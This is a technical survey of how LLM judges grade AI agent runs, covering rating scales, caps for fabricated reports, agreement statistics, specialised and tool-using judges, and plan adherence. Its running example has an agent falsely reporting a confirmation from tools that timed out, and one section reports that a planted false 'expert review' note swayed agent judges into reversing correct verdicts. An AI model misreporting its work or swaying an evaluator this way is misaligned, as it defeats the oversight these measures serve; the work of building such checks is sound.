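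Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges came closer to the human averages on finer scales. With all scores converted to 1–7, judges missed the human average by 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, and by 0.55 on the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. Rounding could explain a good part of this difference, because the human averages were fractions such as 4.6 and the judges gave whole numbers on the two coarser scales. If the human averages were spread evenly, even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would miss by 0.25 points on average. Li and colleagues avoided this rounding error by allowing fractions on every scale.

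Neither study graded agent trajectories, but both suggest that the length of the scale matters less than the material being graded. Li and colleagues found that changing the scale moved the overall ICC by at most 0.05, while switching from sentence similarity to open-ended answers lowered it from 0.905 to 0.517 on the same 0–5 scale. A sensible scale has no more levels than the evaluator can describe, because if nobody can write an anchor that separates a 7 from an 8, the judge has to invent the difference. Scores from different scales also shouldn't be compared, because a model doesn't simply change its scores in proportion to the scale. When Li and colleagues converted each model's scores for open-ended answers to a common range, the model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged only 0.74.

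### Means, weights and caps

Suppose a judge grades the train run on four five-point scales: 5 for the plan, 4 for tool use, 5 for the plan revision and 1 for the truthfulness of the final report. The overall grade depends on the rule for combining the four grades.

| Rule | Calculation | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 4 + 5 + 1) / 4 | 3.75 |
| Weighted sum, 40% on truthfulness | 0.2 × (5 + 4 + 5) + 0.4 × 1 | 3.2 |
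| Hard cap for a false report | at most 1 | 1 |

The mean makes the run look fairly good because competent work elsewhere compensates for the false statement. Truthfulness would need about 73% of the weight to bring the grade below 2, and the other three grades would then hardly matter in honest runs. A hard cap avoids this by limiting the grade when the agent does something unacceptable and otherwise leaving it unchanged.

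Wang and colleagues build such a cap into their planning rubric. A trajectory gets the lowest grade, 1, if the agent claims to have used a tool but the log has no such call, or if it attributes specific facts to a tool whose responses omit or contradict them. The train run shows why the rubric needs both conditions. The agent called the fare-rules tool twice and both calls timed out, so its claim of a confirmation meets only the second condition.

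Wen and colleagues apply a similar idea in training. They reward a planning model for structure, personalisation and teaching quality, then subtract a fixed penalty if the plan would crash, for instance because two steps each wait for the other. They adjust the weights of the three rewards during training, but not the penalty, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a broken plan. Subtraction guarantees this only if the penalty is larger than anything the other rewards can add, while a cap doesn't need that tuning.

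When a fabrication caps the overall grade, a judge that wrongly reports one can lower a perfect run's grade by four points, compared with one point in a plain mean of four grades. If every requirement becomes a cap, long tasks with many requirements also become much harder to pass. An agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of 3 requirements in 73% of runs but all of 13 in only 25%.

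Jang and colleagues report both a weighted sum and the share of tasks in which the agent met every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% on the weighted sum and met every criterion in 55.4% of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.5 35B were about six points apart on the weighted sum (48.8% and 42.5%), but GPT-5.4 mini fully completed two and a half times as many tasks (19.0% against 7.6%). The stricter measure is more informative for someone who wants tasks finished, while the weighted sum is more informative for a developer checking whether a weak agent is improving, because the strict figure may stay near zero for a long time.

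Grades from several judges also have to be combined. Wang and colleagues take the median of three. If two judges miss the false statement in the train run and give it a 5, while the third notices it and gives a 1, the median is 5 and doesn't reflect the one correct grade. Their procedure guards against this by sending a trajectory to another review whenever the scores differ by two points or more, or when the judges disagree about a critical fault. They discard cases that remain unclear.

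### Why a mean of grades can mislead

Grades on an anchored scale are ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the steps between grades may not be equally large. In the planning rubric of Wang and colleagues, an agent drops from 5 to 4 for one or two redundant calls and from 2 to 1 for making something up, but averaging the grades counts both drops as the same loss.

The values assigned to the levels of a rating scale can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A gets a 3 in each of two runs, and agent B gets a 5 and a 2. B leads, with a mean of 3.5 against 3. If the evaluator thinks the gap between 2 and 3 matters most and gives the five levels the values 0, 1, 6, 8 and 10, the order of the levels is unchanged, but A leads by 6 to 5.5. The anchors don't determine which set of values is right, so the ranking depends on an assumption that isn't visible in the mean.

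To average five-point grades with measures that run from 0 to 1, Wen and colleagues subtract 1 from each grade and divide by 4, so a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1. Dividing the original grade by 5 instead would give the worst possible run a score of 0.2.

Mean grades are useful for spotting changes across many runs, as long as the evaluator also reports how many runs received each grade. A mean of 3.75 could come from consistently decent work, or from most runs earning a 5 and nearly a third getting a 1 for a fabrication.

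### Measuring agreement between graders

Evaluators usually check a judge's grades by comparing them with grades from people. Different statistics can give quite different impressions of the same data. Here are invented grades for ten runs. The last resembles the train run, and in it the human caught a false statement that the judge missed.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
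| Human | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

**Exact agreement** is the share of runs with identical grades, here 6 of 10, or 60%. **Off-by-one agreement** also accepts a difference of one point, which raises the share to 90%. This is a generous standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every run a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

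**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction. The differences in the table add up to 6 points, so the error is 0.6. Dividing by the scale's range of 4 gives 0.15, which can be compared with results from other scales. Bias is the average difference with direction included, and the judge in the table grades 0.4 points too high on average. A small bias alone does not show that a judge is accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. TextBlob, an older word-based sentiment program that Vaugrante and Hagendorff used for comparison, had a bias of only 0.02 points on the seven-point scale but missed the human rating by 1.46 points on average.

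**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed exact agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same mix of grades at random. The human in the table used every grade in 20% of runs. The judge gave a 4 in 50% of runs, a 3 in 20%, and each of the others in 10%. Multiplying the two shares for each grade and adding up gives $p_e = 0.2$, so

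$$\kappa = \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.5$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This basic form of kappa doesn't account for the size of a disagreement, so the grades of 1 and 4 in run 10 and the grades of 5 and 4 in run 2 count equally as disagreements.

**Krippendorff's alpha** can take the size of a disagreement into account. It also works with more than two graders and with missing grades:

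$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades of the same run, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two grades drawn from the whole pool. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, the ten runs give $D_o = (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/10 = 1.2$. The pool of 20 grades gives $D_e \approx 3.49$, so $\alpha \approx 0.66$. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha is 0.51, close to kappa. Anyone reporting an alpha should therefore say how they measured disagreement.

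High raw agreement can go with a low kappa when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a human and a judge each check 100 runs for fabricated tool results and each flag 5, but only one of those runs is the same. They agree on that run and on the 91 that neither flagged, so $p_o = 0.92$. By chance alone they would already agree on $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$ of the runs, which leaves

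$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

The judge missed four of the five fabrications but still had 92% raw agreement. A judge that never flagged anything would have 95% raw agreement and a kappa of 0. If half the runs contained fabrications and the judge flagged half, 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. So kappas from two sets of runs aren't directly comparable if the fault is more common in one set than in the other.

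Easy cases can also inflate raw agreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 60 judge set-ups mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer supplied, and reported an average accuracy of 96.5%. They treated the verdict as correct on the 429 answers where all 60 agreed, so the judges could not be wrong on those. On the 47 most disputed answers, which a person resolved, accuracy was 64.4%.

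The ICC also depends on the mix of cases. Of the six benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study, MT-Bench had both the smallest error on the 0–5 scale (0.085 of the range) and the lowest ICC (0.517). If most answers deserve similar scores, a judge can stay close to the human average without telling better answers from worse ones.

Cut-offs for acceptable agreement are conventions. Wen and colleagues accepted their judges only if kappa against human graders reached 0.65 and alpha across judges from different developers reached 0.5. Wang and colleagues had two people choose the better trajectory in 291 pairs and got kappas from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety refusals, which they describe as substantial to almost perfect. For a rare but serious fault such as a false report, it also helps to count how many of the cases that people found were caught by the judge. In the fabrication example the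 judge caught one in five, a result that is easier to act on than a kappa of 0.16.

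## Designing the judge: one general judge or several specialised ones

Besides a rubric and a scale, the evaluator has to decide whether to give the judge a correct run for comparison, how much of the log to show it, and how many questions to ask it in one call. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that existing judges combine several such choices, so it is hard to tell which one produced a good result.

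### With or without a reference trajectory

Some evaluation tools, such as LangChain's AgentEvals, can compare a run with a single reference trajectory, but this penalizes an agent for taking another valid route. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found alternative valid routes in GTA, a benchmark for agents that work with tools and images. GTA supplies only one correct trajectory per request, and listing every valid one would be impractical.

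A reference-free judge works from the request, the available tools and the log. It can accept a sequence of steps that nobody foresaw, but it has to use its own standard of good work. A middle course is to give the judge the facts, such as that the right ticket is for train C, without prescribing the steps the agent should take.

The order of tool calls can affect the grade even when a judge compares each step only with the steps before it. Kim and colleagues tested an earlier method, PIPA, which scores how consistent each state of a run is with the previous ones. Their test runs were all correct and efficient and differed only in the order of the tool calls, so every run should have scored close to 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, PIPA averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0, while their own method, TRACE, averaged 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3.

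### What the judge sees and what it is asked

According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), research on judges has mostly varied the judge and kept the evidence it sees the same. *trajectory-judge* varied the evidence, using runs from a simulated support desk. It inserted one error into each correct run, so every faulty run has a matching correct one. Four of the six kinds of error, such as a refund without an eligibility check, leave the agent's final reply unchanged.

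A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors, depending on the kind. It flagged the clean twins just as often, because their requests and replies were identical, so the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of clean twins flagged was zero. When the same model received the full run and an instruction to check each step, it flagged every one of these errors and none of the clean runs, a difference of 1.00. When it received the full run but was asked only about the reply, the difference was 0.69, so the judge needed both the full run and the instruction to check each step to separate all the faulty runs from the clean ones.

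The instruction to check each step also had a weakness, which appeared with another kind of error, where the reply contained one of four invented promises. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The false statement in the train run is also in the closing message, so an evaluator who wants to catch such statements should ask the judge about that message explicitly.

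Some evaluators deliberately withhold the trajectory from the judge. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge receives the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and a single criterion. This works for grading the result, but the log omits calls that changed nothing, such as the two timeouts in the train run.

A judge can also grade one step at a time. *Counsel* gives its judge only the information the agent had at that step, which is all a judge would have when checking a live agent. Once a run is over, the evaluator can choose whether to show the judge what happened next.

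### Hindsight

Suppose the refund marks in the train run turned out to be wrong and the ticket was not refundable. A judge that knew this could call step 5 a mistake because it led to the wrong ticket. A judge that knew only what the agent knew could still call the step reasonable, since its grade would measure whether the decision was sound rather than whether the step helped.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much hindsight changes the grades, using ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The judge was JEV, a commercial model that answers multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. JEV scored each action from 0 to 1 on whether it had helped.

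| Action | Judge sees the run up to the action | Plus the action's immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Without hindsight, JEV gave its highest score to the mistake of putting the mug in the cabinet too early. The immediate result made this worse, because the task looked nearly done with the mug in the cabinet. When JEV could see the whole run, it scored the steps towards the microwave higher. But it still gave the premature placement 0.60, more than it gave the trip to the microwave that the task required.

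A judge that sees a successful ending may raise every action's score. Liu and colleagues checked for this on 462 runs by comparing actions that achieved a subgoal with actions that changed nothing. JEV scored the useful actions only 0.05 higher when they asked whether the task would succeed, but 0.36 higher when they asked whether the action had helped.

They then used the scores as extra rewards when training a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. The environment determines whether the trained agent succeeds, so this test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the scores.

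| Question to the judge | Judge sees | Success of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, reward for the outcome only | – | 72.8% |
| Will the task succeed? | Earlier steps | 79.0% |
| Did the action help? | Earlier steps | 78.3% |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole run | 69.3% |
| Did the action help? | Whole run | 82.9% |

The lead of about four points over the versions without hindsight is not much larger than the variation between evaluation runs. On a set of online shopping tasks, where the results varied less, hindsight with the question about helping again scored highest, at 71.4% against at most 68.3% for the others. No run in either environment was longer than 30 actions. Judging cost $22 to $30 per training run, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 19,200 trajectories.

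Hindsight is useful for finding out which steps mattered. When judging a decision, it is safer to cut the log off at the point where the agent made it, because a judge told to ignore later events can still see them.

### Agent GPA

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) argues that a judge which must assess many criteria in one pass is overloaded and gives coarse scores. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed test of specialised judges. Its goal, plan and action (GPA) framework, developed mainly at the data company Snowflake, defines seven measures and gives each aspect of a run its own judge.

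| Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Does the result satisfy the user's goal? |
| Plan quality | Would the plan reach the goal with the available tools, without needless steps? |
| Tool selection | Did the agent choose the most suitable tool for each subtask? |
| Plan adherence | Did the agent carry out the plan it stated? |
| Tool calling | Were the arguments valid, and did the agent read the results correctly? |
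| Logical consistency | Does each step follow from earlier information and from the instructions? |
| Execution efficiency | Did the agent avoid redundant or wasteful actions? |

An agent can follow a bad plan faithfully or reach the goal by a wasteful route, so a high grade on one measure doesn't imply a high grade on another. Jia and colleagues tested judges for every measure except goal fulfilment.

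Each judge is a separate call to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its own two-part prompt. The fixed part defines the measure and the scale. The domain-specific part describes the agent system and includes one or two examples of human-labelled errors and an answer template. For one system, this part describes a manager agent that delegates work to a search agent, which writes a new plan after at most four tool calls. The plan-adherence judge must then compare each group of calls with the latest plan.

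The prompts also restrict each judge to its own criterion. The tool-selection judge must ignore wrong arguments, which the tool-calling judge grades. The plan-quality judge must assess the first plan using only what was available when the agent wrote it, and must not mention anything that happened afterwards. When the agent revises its plan, the judge may consider the errors that led to the revision. These rules are meant to prevent hindsight, but the judge still receives the whole log.

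Every judge grades from 0 to 3. The prompts describe what earns a 3 and what earns a 0, but describe 1 and 2 together as "middle scores". For efficiency, a 3 means the agent performed each relevant action exactly once, and a 0 means loops and duplicated work dominated the run. The train run repeated one call, so it would get a middle score, but the prompt doesn't specify whether that should be a 1 or a 2.

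The main test used runs from TRAIL, a dataset in which experts have marked the errors. Jia and colleagues took 117 runs on GAIA questions, developed the prompts on 58 of them and tested on the other 59, which contained 281 marked errors. Together the six specialised judges found 267 of the errors (95%) and located 241 (86%) by citing the right step. TRAIL's own general judge found at most 154 (55%) and located at most 138 (49%). Giving it a description of the agent system raised the number it located from 87 to 138 but barely changed the number it found. The specialised judges' advantage was largest on minor errors, of which they found 81% and the general judge at most 30%.

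The six judges differ a good deal. In the table below, precision is the share of a judge's flags that marked errors within its own subject, and alpha measures the agreement between five repeated gradings of the same runs.

| Judge | Errors in its subject | Found | Located | Precision | Same grade as a human | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 72% | 0.76 | 88.1% | 0.732 |
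| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 83% | 0.76 | 35.6% | 0.934 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 86% | 0.52 | 86.4% | 0.827 |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 57% | 0.37 | 69.5% | 0.628 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97% | 64% | 0.65 | 86.8% | 0.907 |
| Tool calling | 128 | 97% | 41% | 0.88 | 72.5% | 0.878 |

After Jia and colleagues merged the two middle grades, the judges gave the same grade as a human in 73.1% of cases on average. The efficiency judge was the most consistent from run to run but agreed least with people, so its high alpha doesn't show that its grades were right. Jia and colleagues suspect that it also marked agents down for errors unrelated to efficiency. Their appendix reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between this judge and human graders. Unweighted kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so this figure and the 35.6% raw agreement must come from different grades or from treating the scale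 differently.

On 17 runs by Snowflake's own data-analysis agent, the efficiency judge agreed with people 88% of the time. For these runs, however, its domain-specific instructions were to check whether the database query matched what the user wanted, which is closer to correctness than to efficiency. The domain-specific part of a prompt can thus move a measure far from its definition.

To make the plan-quality judge more consistent, Jia and colleagues used OpenEvolve, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Alpha rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The program rewarded prompts whose grades varied little between repeats, whether or not those grades agreed with people's, so a judge that gave every run a 3 would have received the maximum reward. The higher alpha suggests that the new prompt still distinguished between runs, but not that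 it did so more accurately.

### How much of the gain comes from specialisation

The general judge had one chance to notice each error and the specialised judges had up to six, which alone could explain much of the difference. If a judge finds 55% of errors and its repeated attempts are independent, four attempts will find $1 - 0.45^4$, or about 96%. Real attempts by one model are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. Still, the reported precision and recall imply about 2.6 flags per annotated error, so the judges often found the same error. A fairer control would run the general judge six times and pool its flags.

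The prompts differed too. Jia and colleagues tuned their judges to miss as few issues as possible, and in each prompt they tell the judge to be critical and list every issue. The general judge received the description of the agent system but apparently not the labelled examples.

A judge can find nearly every error by flagging nearly everything. An 8-billion-parameter judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Precision figures help detect this problem, and Agent GPA's are low for plan adherence (0.52) and plan quality (0.37). Jia and colleagues expect the true precision to be higher because, when they read the judges' output, they found real errors that the human annotators had missed.

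Their reply is plausible, but the published figures appear to exclude such discoveries. The plan-quality results are consistent with a judge that flagged 10 of the 14 errors in its subject and 17 of the other 267 annotated errors. Those counts give a precision of 10/27, or 0.37, and an accuracy of 260/281, or 92.5%, exactly as reported. The other five judges' figures can also be reproduced by counting only the 281 annotated errors. If the figures were calculated this way, precision measures how well a judge kept to its own subject. It doesn't measure how often the judge flagged sound work, which an evaluator who has to read every flag would want to know.

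The headline 95% result also depends on who decides whether a judge has found an error. For that figure, human annotators compared the judge's output with the marked errors. In later experiments, another language model did this and was stricter. With identical prompts, the share of tool-calling errors counted as found fell from 96.9% to 78.6%, and the share of plan-quality errors fell from 71.4% to 52.4%. The share for logical consistency barely changed.

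All later comparisons of prompts use this automatic checker. GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts based on the judge's mistakes, raised the plan-quality judge's score from 52.4% to 76.2%, a gain of about three errors, since the test set has only 14 plan errors. On coding runs from TRAIL, the tool-calling judge found 70.8% of errors with only the fixed part of its prompt. Adding handwritten domain-specific instructions lowered this to 55.5%, so advice about a particular system can evidently make a judge worse. With GEPA's version of the prompt, the judge found 84.7%.

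GEPA's version was also less consistent. Alpha for tool calling on the coding runs fell from 0.829 before optimisation to 0.539 after it. OpenEvolve then raised it to 0.743. Jia and colleagues present this as a 38% improvement, which it is over GEPA's version, but the judge was still less consistent than before optimisation.

Separate judges cost more because each has to read the log again. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), judging a trial took about 90,000 tokens on average, of which 79,000 were input. The clarification rubric alone cost around 3.5 cents per trial, and the judge and simulated customer together cost $0.59 per trial. LiteTrajEval, by contrast, grades a run in a single call.

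The experiments don't show whether six specialised questions work better than six general ones, but separate grades have a practical use. Efficiency and tool calling were the only pair of judges that flagged largely the same runs (kappa 0.47), so a team that needs to save money could try merging those two first. The plan-quality judge overlapped with almost none of the others. This may be because bad plans are a distinct kind of failure, or because that judge's grades were the noisiest.

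### TRACE

TRACE, a method by Kim and colleagues, instead splits the work by preparing a different selection of evidence for each question. It builds an "evidence bank" that records the tool, input and result of every tool call but leaves out the agent's reasoning.

To detect hallucination, the judge gets one of the agent's thoughts and the entries from earlier steps, and decides whether the thought follows from them. A claim that was unsupported when the agent made it still counts as a hallucination, even if later results confirm it. So does a true fact that the agent remembers from training, if no tool returned it. The check covers the agent's thoughts, so an evaluator would have to apply it to the closing message as well to catch step 8 of the train run.

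Efficiency uses hindsight. After the agent has given a correct answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of entries that supports it, and the score is

$$\text{Eff} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_n$ is the full bank and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ the necessary part. The train run has five entries. If the judge keeps the search, the booking and the email, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Both calls to the fare-rules tool count as waste, although the first was sensible when the agent made it. The score also can't reveal that a shorter route existed, since it only looks for unnecessary calls among those the agent made.

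The third measure, adaptivity, applies after a tool fails. The judge checks whether the agent's next thought acknowledges the failure and whether its next action is a sensible alternative. In the train run, the agent would probably fail this check after the first timeout, when it retried the identical call, and pass after the second, when it revised its plan.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures into correct GTA trajectories, so that they knew the right grade for each step. They compared TRACE with a plain judge that read the whole trajectory. The table shows the accuracy of the plain judge, then of TRACE, in per cent.

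| Judge model | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 |

TRACE helped most with efficiency and helped small models more than large ones. On a second dataset, which tested only efficiency, the 8B model gained 19 points, while the larger models ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.8. An inserted step is easier to recognise as unnecessary than many steps in a real run, where a search that found nothing may have ruled something out. Because TRACE changes both the evidence and how it asks the questions, the results don't isolate the effect of the evidence bank.

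Kim and colleagues report resource use only as time. Llama 70B was nearly as accurate as the larger commercial models and took as little as a third of their time per query.

When nine agents were graded with TRACE, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both had an overall accuracy of about 53%, but after a tool failure GPT-4.1 found a sensible alternative in 81% of cases and o3-mini in 63%. A high score didn't always indicate a capable agent. Mistral 7B got an almost perfect hallucination score with an accuracy of 1.5%, because it tended to stop when it couldn't proceed and so made few claims. Scores also varied with the judge. The Llama 70B agent's efficiency score was 0.71 with o3-mini as the judge and 0.88 with Claude.

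### Judges that inspect the environment

The judges described so far rely on the evidence the evaluator gives them. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts them with judges that are agents and can use tools to fetch missing evidence. For the train run, such a judge could open the booking system and check that the ticket is refundable.

Zhuge and colleagues introduced the agent judge in 2024 for software development tasks. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), their judge agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a simple model judge, and cut evaluation time from 86 hours to 2.

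*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is a broader test, with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the software replays the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge can inspect. The judge must decide whether the agent succeeded, so AJ-Bench mainly tests how well a judge can verify results, not how well it can grade a plan or a recovery.

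In the main comparison, tools raised both models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Shi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with tools can match the strongest models without them. This holds for DeepSeek, but GPT-5-mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1). On the file tasks, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69.8 to 62.7.

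The error rates show where the improvement came from. These are DeepSeek's, without tools and then with them.

| Tasks | Failures passed as successes | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Deep web search | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

With tools, the judge rejected far fewer good results on the file tasks but still passed about half of the bad ones. On deep web search, it passed more bad results than it did without tools. An evaluator who worries mainly about undetected failures would therefore gain much less from the tools than they might expect from the F1 scores.

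The judge more often misread a tool's output or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence than chose the wrong tool, which it seldom did. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, found the leftover copies and considered the correct reading of the task, but still accepted the agent's reading as "defensible". Allowing more turns with the tools improved the scores, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

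Shi and colleagues say that agent judging costs substantially more, but they don't give an amount. Because of the cost, they included only two models in the main comparison and evaluated four others on a subset of tasks. Each office run also needed its own cloud machine to replay the agent's actions.

A judge can gather the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four agent judges a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then failed the run anyway. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the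 note.

Asserting an error in a note influenced the judge far more than asking the judge to check for it. Notes attributed to an earlier model judge had less effect than those attributed to an expert, but the effect was still substantial. This is a risk for any evaluator who uses a cheap judge to screen runs and passes its verdict to a more expensive one. Brown and colleagues tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful reversals but also prevented some notes from correcting a judge's mistakes.

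## Grading plans and whether agents follow them

Planning needs two grades, one for the plan's quality and one for how closely the agent follows it, because a good plan doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In the train task, the two grades can combine in four ways.

| Plan | Agent follows it | Agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Good: search, check the fare rules, book, send the email | Books train C, the cheapest refundable train | Skips the check and books train B, which is not refundable |
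| Bad: search, book the cheapest train, send the email | Books train B | Notices the refund marks and books train C |

The user gets the right ticket in two of the four cases, once because the agent followed its plan and once because it departed from it. A developer who knows only that the agent booked train B can't tell whether to improve how the agent plans or how well it follows its plans.

### Grading the plan

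In *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024), Huang, Zhong and colleagues presented UltraTool, a benchmark that tests planning separately from tool use. The model writes a plan in plain language before it sees any tools. GPT-4 then compares the plan with a reference plan and scores it from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, with an overall score as well:

- accuracy: the plan serves the aims of the request
- completeness: it covers every task and constraint
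- executability: the steps are logical and an agent could carry them out in order
- syntactic soundness: the grammar is correct
- structural rationality: the steps form a well-organised tree
- efficiency: there is no needless complexity

The overall planning scores barely separated the 14 models, all lying between 60 and 74 on the English tasks when converted to a 100-point scale. Llama 2 7B got 65 for planning but chose the right tool for only 2% of steps, against 89% for GPT-4. Part of that gap comes from small models failing to produce the required output format, but the judge may also have given high scores to plans that merely read well. Grammar scores did not help identify the stronger models, since Llama 2 13B scored higher than GPT-4. Human experts scored 140 samples, and their scores correlated highly with those GPT-4 gave as the judge. The correlation could be high even if GPT-4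 scored every plan too high.

When a task's rules are known exactly, a program can check the plan instead. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks written in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal model of its rules. A plan is valid if each action is possible when it is taken and the goal is achieved at the end. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance, but only 40% when it acted step by step. An agent acting step by step could always have written a whole plan first and then followed it, so the drop comes from how the agents worked. Ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in under 10% of episodes. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes unsolvable tasks and broken tools among its 4,209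 cases. UltraTool's six dimensions don't obviously cover plans in which the agent correctly concludes that the task can't be done.

Most real tasks have no formal rulebook, so the evaluator needs a judge. A September 2026 study by Oota, Herrera and colleagues, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gives its plan judge the user's goal, the tools available when the agent wrote the plan, and the first plan, but no reference plan. The judge checks whether the plan covers the goal, chooses suitable tools, uses them in ways they support, puts clear steps in a sensible order and avoids needless work. It scores the plan from 0 to 3, using a description of each score. For example, a 2 is for a feasible plan with minor issues such as small omissions or weak ordering, and a 1 is for a plan with problems that could prevent success.

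Unlike Agent GPA's plan-quality judge, this one doesn't see the execution, so a failure during the run can't affect its grade. A judge that saw the execution might criticise the plan in the train run for relying on a tool that timed out. The plan grade would then partly measure the outcome, and using it to test whether good plans lead to success would be circular.

### Declared and executed plans

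Oota and colleagues tested three models on household tasks in text (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Before starting, the agent declared one of four planning modes:

- predefined: write the full plan and follow it without changes
- sequential: do one step at a time and revise the rest as results come in
- hierarchical: split the task into subgoals, and those into smaller tasks
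- search: write several competing plans, try each and keep the best result

The agent then received its own plan as text and worked in an ordinary loop of thinking, acting and reading the result. Nothing forced it to keep to the plan. A rule-based program checked whether the agent's actions matched every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

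| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The study's headline range of 22–45% covers the first three benchmarks but omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench.

Longer plans were preserved less often, partly because one missed step fails the whole plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek preserved 36.7% of its plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. The second figure is close to the roughly 24% expected if each step were as likely to be preserved in a longer plan as in a shorter one. Gemma's rate fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, while the same calculation predicts about 36%. Gemma's longer plans tended to be hierarchical, and the ordinary loop preserved only 0.8% of its hierarchical plans on ALFWorld.

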